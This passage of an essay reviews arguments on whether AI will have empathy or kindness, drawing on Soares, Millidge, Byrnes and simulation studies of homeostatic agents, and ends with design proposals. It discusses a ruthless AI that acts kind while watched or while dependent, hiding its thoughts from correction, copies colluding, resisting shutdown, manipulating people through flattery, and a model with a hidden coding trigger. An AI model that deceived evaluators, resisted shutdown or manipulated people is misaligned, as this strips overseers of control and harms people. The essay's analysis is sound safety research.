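In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares gives a different reason to expect AI to lack kindness. He finds it plausible that people model others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain can easily cause pain of one's own. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or several separate parts that each serve some of pain's functions, and it might represent humans in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself. The experiences that make a child empathic could then produce no empathy in the AI.

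Soares also worries about how an AI's values might change when it reflects on them. Suppose it cares about a smiling person in front of its camera but not about people far away. The AI might resolve this inconsistency by caring about no one, whereas a human who noticed the same inconsistency might decide to care about everyone.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) starts from a similar picture of the brain and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The brain has only a few basic rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but a person meets countless situations, so the brain must learn to predict how good or bad a new one will be. If it represents "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" in similar ways, it will apply what it has learned about the first to the second, and her injury will seem bad too. A brain could avoid this by storing every concept twice, once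 for itself and once for others, but that would take at least twice the space and twice the experience.

On this view, empathy needs no special machinery and should be common among mammals. Millidge cites experiments in which rats wouldn't pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. An AI that learns to predict rewards might develop empathy for humans in the same way, particularly if it learns mostly from human text. Millidge accepts that the AI's very different body and circumstances would make this less likely.

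If empathy comes so easily, we need to explain why people with psychopathy have so little. Millidge attributes this to a general difficulty in learning which situations are rewarding or painful, which also explains their risk-taking and their trouble learning from punishment. This would make them poor examples of capable minds that merely lack kindness. But it is uncertain whether they have the underactive amygdala that Millidge cites, and in Newman and Kosson's experiment, offenders with psychopathy had trouble learning from punishment only while pursuing a reward.

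Byrnes rejects Millidge's theory in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). A child who loves tofu might expect to love feta because they look alike, but only until the first bite. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. The baby's brain would soon learn that hugs given to other people don't feel like anything, and the pleasure would disappear. Adults do have empathy, so Byrnes concludes that some evolved mechanism must stop the brain from unlearning it.

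Millidge largely concedes the point about AI. In the discussion under his post, he agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, and suggests that developers could use it as a starting point and strengthen it before it disappears. A commenter on Byrnes's reply suggests that children may learn to care about others because they depend on them, so that a happy family predicts a well-fed child. Byrnes doubts that this lesson would last. As a child he learned not to drive, because it was dangerous and illegal, but he began driving without hesitation once he was old enough. If he is right, an AI that learned to cooperate while it depended on people might stop when it no longer needed them.

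In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated agents that learned to keep their own internal states in balance, as an animal keeps itself fed and warm. The agents helped a partner only when the researchers linked their internal states, so that the partner's distress made the agent's own state worse. Being able to observe the partner's state wasn't enough. An earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), concludes that agents motivated only to regulate themselves need this link before they will help anyone.

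This is what Byrnes would predict, since understanding a partner's needs didn't lead to concern. It isn't a strong test of Millidge's theory, though, because the environments were very simple, and spillover requires a rich picture of the world in which self and others overlap.

Yoshida and Man also found that agents could learn to infer a partner's state from its outward expressions, by working out which state would produce the same expressions in themselves. This method assumes the partner is built much like the agent, so it supports Soares's point about architecture. An AI that interpreted a human face this way could easily get it wrong.

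### What difference does it make that AI models can be copied?

Suppose that any given person or AI model has a 1% chance of lacking kindness. Among a million people, about 10,000 would lack it, and the other 990,000 could restrain them. A million copies of one AI model all come from the same training run, so they would all be kind or all lack kindness. The expected number without kindness is 10,000 in both cases, but with the copies there is a 99% chance that the actual number is zero and a 1% chance that it is a million.

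Developers also train many models. If each training run has a 99% chance of producing a kind model, then 50 independent runs have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of producing at least one that isn't kind.

This figure depends heavily on the 1% rate, which comes from humans, and no evidence supports using it for AI. The chance of at least one failure in 50 runs would be about 5% if the rate were 0.1%, and more than 99% if it were 10%.

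The chance of at least one failure in 50 training runs also depends on whether the runs are independent. Developers use similar methods and much of the same text, so their models will tend to succeed or fail together. If each run had a 1% chance of failure and their outcomes always matched, the chance of any failure would still be 1%, but a failure would affect all 50 models, leaving no kind ones to help restrain the unkind ones.

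The claim that copies of a model are all kind or all unkind is also a simplification, because copies can behave differently in different situations. In the experiment where a model gave malicious answers only when its instructions mentioned coding, some copies could be behaving badly while others behaved well, which makes them a bit more like a human population. But the well-behaved copies would also behave badly if their instructions mentioned coding.

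Finally, the calculation ignores testing. Nobody can raise the same child a thousand times and keep the kindest result, but developers can discard a bad model and train another. How much this helps depends on how common bad models are. Imagine 1,000 training runs and a test that catches 90% of unkind models and passes every kind one:

| Share of runs that produce an unkind model | Unkind models that pass | Kind models that pass | Share of passing models that are unkind |
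|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 990 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

The same test works very well in the first case but is nearly useless in the second. Byrnes's view is even more pessimistic than the second row, since he expects every superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone finds a new technique. If he is right, a tool that exposed a model's hidden motives would find bad ones every time, and retraining the same way would produce them again. Developers could instead use the tool's findings to correct the model, but he thinks this would teach it to hide its thoughts.

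One commenter is more hopeful about testing, because developers can watch everything a model does, study its internal workings and replay a situation with small changes, none of which people can do to each other. Byrnes answers that a smart AI will be able to tell a test from the real world. Another commenter expects market pressure to help, because customers won't buy unsafe AI agents. Market pressure should discourage obvious misbehaviour, but customers also see only behaviour, so a ruthless model that acted kindly would sell as well as a kind one.

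### Could others keep an unkind AI in check?

The 990,000 kind people in the example can restrain the other 10,000 because they are about as capable and far more numerous. Such restraint sometimes fails even among humans. Byrnes mentions Stalin, who gained dictatorial control over about 200 million people with only human intelligence. An AI much more capable than any human could be even harder to restrain, however many people opposed it.

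One commenter suggests that AIs that can cooperate would recognise ruthless AIs and refuse to deal with them, so the ruthless ones could still lie, cheat and do a lot of damage but would never gain enough power to take control. Byrnes replies that a ruthless AI would behave well whenever that was to its advantage, unless other AIs could read its mind. The commenter thinks they nearly could, by studying its behaviour closely. People are poor at this, at least after a short conversation with a stranger, and rely more on reputation.

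Copying gives a model a reputational reason for restraint. A person who cheats mainly damages their own reputation, but if one copy of a model cheats and others find out, they have reason to distrust all the copies. But copies may also be unusually good at working together. Byrnes points out that ruthless copies could cooperate if their goals were about the state of the world rather than about themselves. Two copies that each wanted more money for themselves would be rivals, but two that both wanted a particular company to succeed would be allies.

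All this assumes that some of the AIs are kind, or at least not ruthless. Byrnes's main reply is that none will be. Even a stable society of AIs might not protect people, because mutual restraint protects those strong enough to take part in it, and humans might not be. Another commenter expects that if AIs enforced laws among themselves but didn't care about humans, we would soon have the legal status of farm animals.

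### Can developers build concern for others into AI?

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) proposes a route to artificial empathy. Two co-authors, Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man, had described in 2019 how to give a machine something to lose. It would monitor variables that represent its own health and try to keep them in balance, and harmful actions would upset that balance. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable) quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

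Damasio's approach is meant to go beyond training a model to recognise emotions and respond sympathetically. Crable compares that kind of training to how sociopaths learn to react to other people's feelings without sharing them. The researchers who studied Oak Ridge had a similar worry about teaching empathy to men with psychopathy. Asking a model to be kinder may not do much either. Lulla told Crable that very prosocial prompts made models "just kind of neutral".

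However, having something to lose doesn't make a person kind. In Decety's experiment, men with psychopathy responded normally to their own imagined pain but not to other people's. The important part of the proposal is therefore the link between the machine's state and people's states, as the simulations by Yoshida and Man also suggest. Such a link is closer to affective empathy than to kindness, since the machine could relieve its distress without helping anyone, by avoiding people who suffer or by weakening the link. A machine built to protect its own health also has a reason to resist being switched off.

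The machine might also suffer. *Artificial consciousness* describes a call to suspend research into artificial consciousness until 2050 for this reason. It also discusses ideas for conscious machines that would suffer less because they would have experiences like the meditative states of Buddhist tradition. It is unclear whether such a machine would still be troubled enough by people's pain to help them.

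*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) suggests giving AI a motive to maximise the reward of others, which would counteract any motive to put itself first. That motive aims directly at other people's welfare, without making the machine vulnerable. But Byrnes warns that an AI which only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Most people want more than pleasure, including a say in how they live.

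Byrnes would therefore start from two human drives. One, which he calls "Sympathy Reward", makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. The other, "Approval Reward", makes it feel good when others think well of us. He believes Approval Reward also leads people to take pride in honesty, follow social norms and respect what others want, all of which would hold back an AI that might otherwise force happiness on everyone. He would leave out drives such as spite.

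Byrnes's most serious doubt is whether wanting approval would restrain an AI with far more power than anyone else. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. An AI that knew it could never be caught might have no such reaction. But people also take pride in honesty when nobody will find out, and some care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them. Byrnes concludes that this kind of pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the designers get the details right. If they don't, an AI that craved approval might flatter people or manipulate them into admiring it.

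Sympathy also has to reach the right targets. Byrnes thinks faces, voices and other simple cues help people recognise whom to care about, but these cues can mislead. An AI that relied on them might ignore some people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Nobody yet knows how to program either drive. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn millions of unlabelled concepts on its own. Before programmers could reward it for making someone happy, they would have to identify which of those concepts meant that a person was happy, and keep track of them as the AI kept learning.
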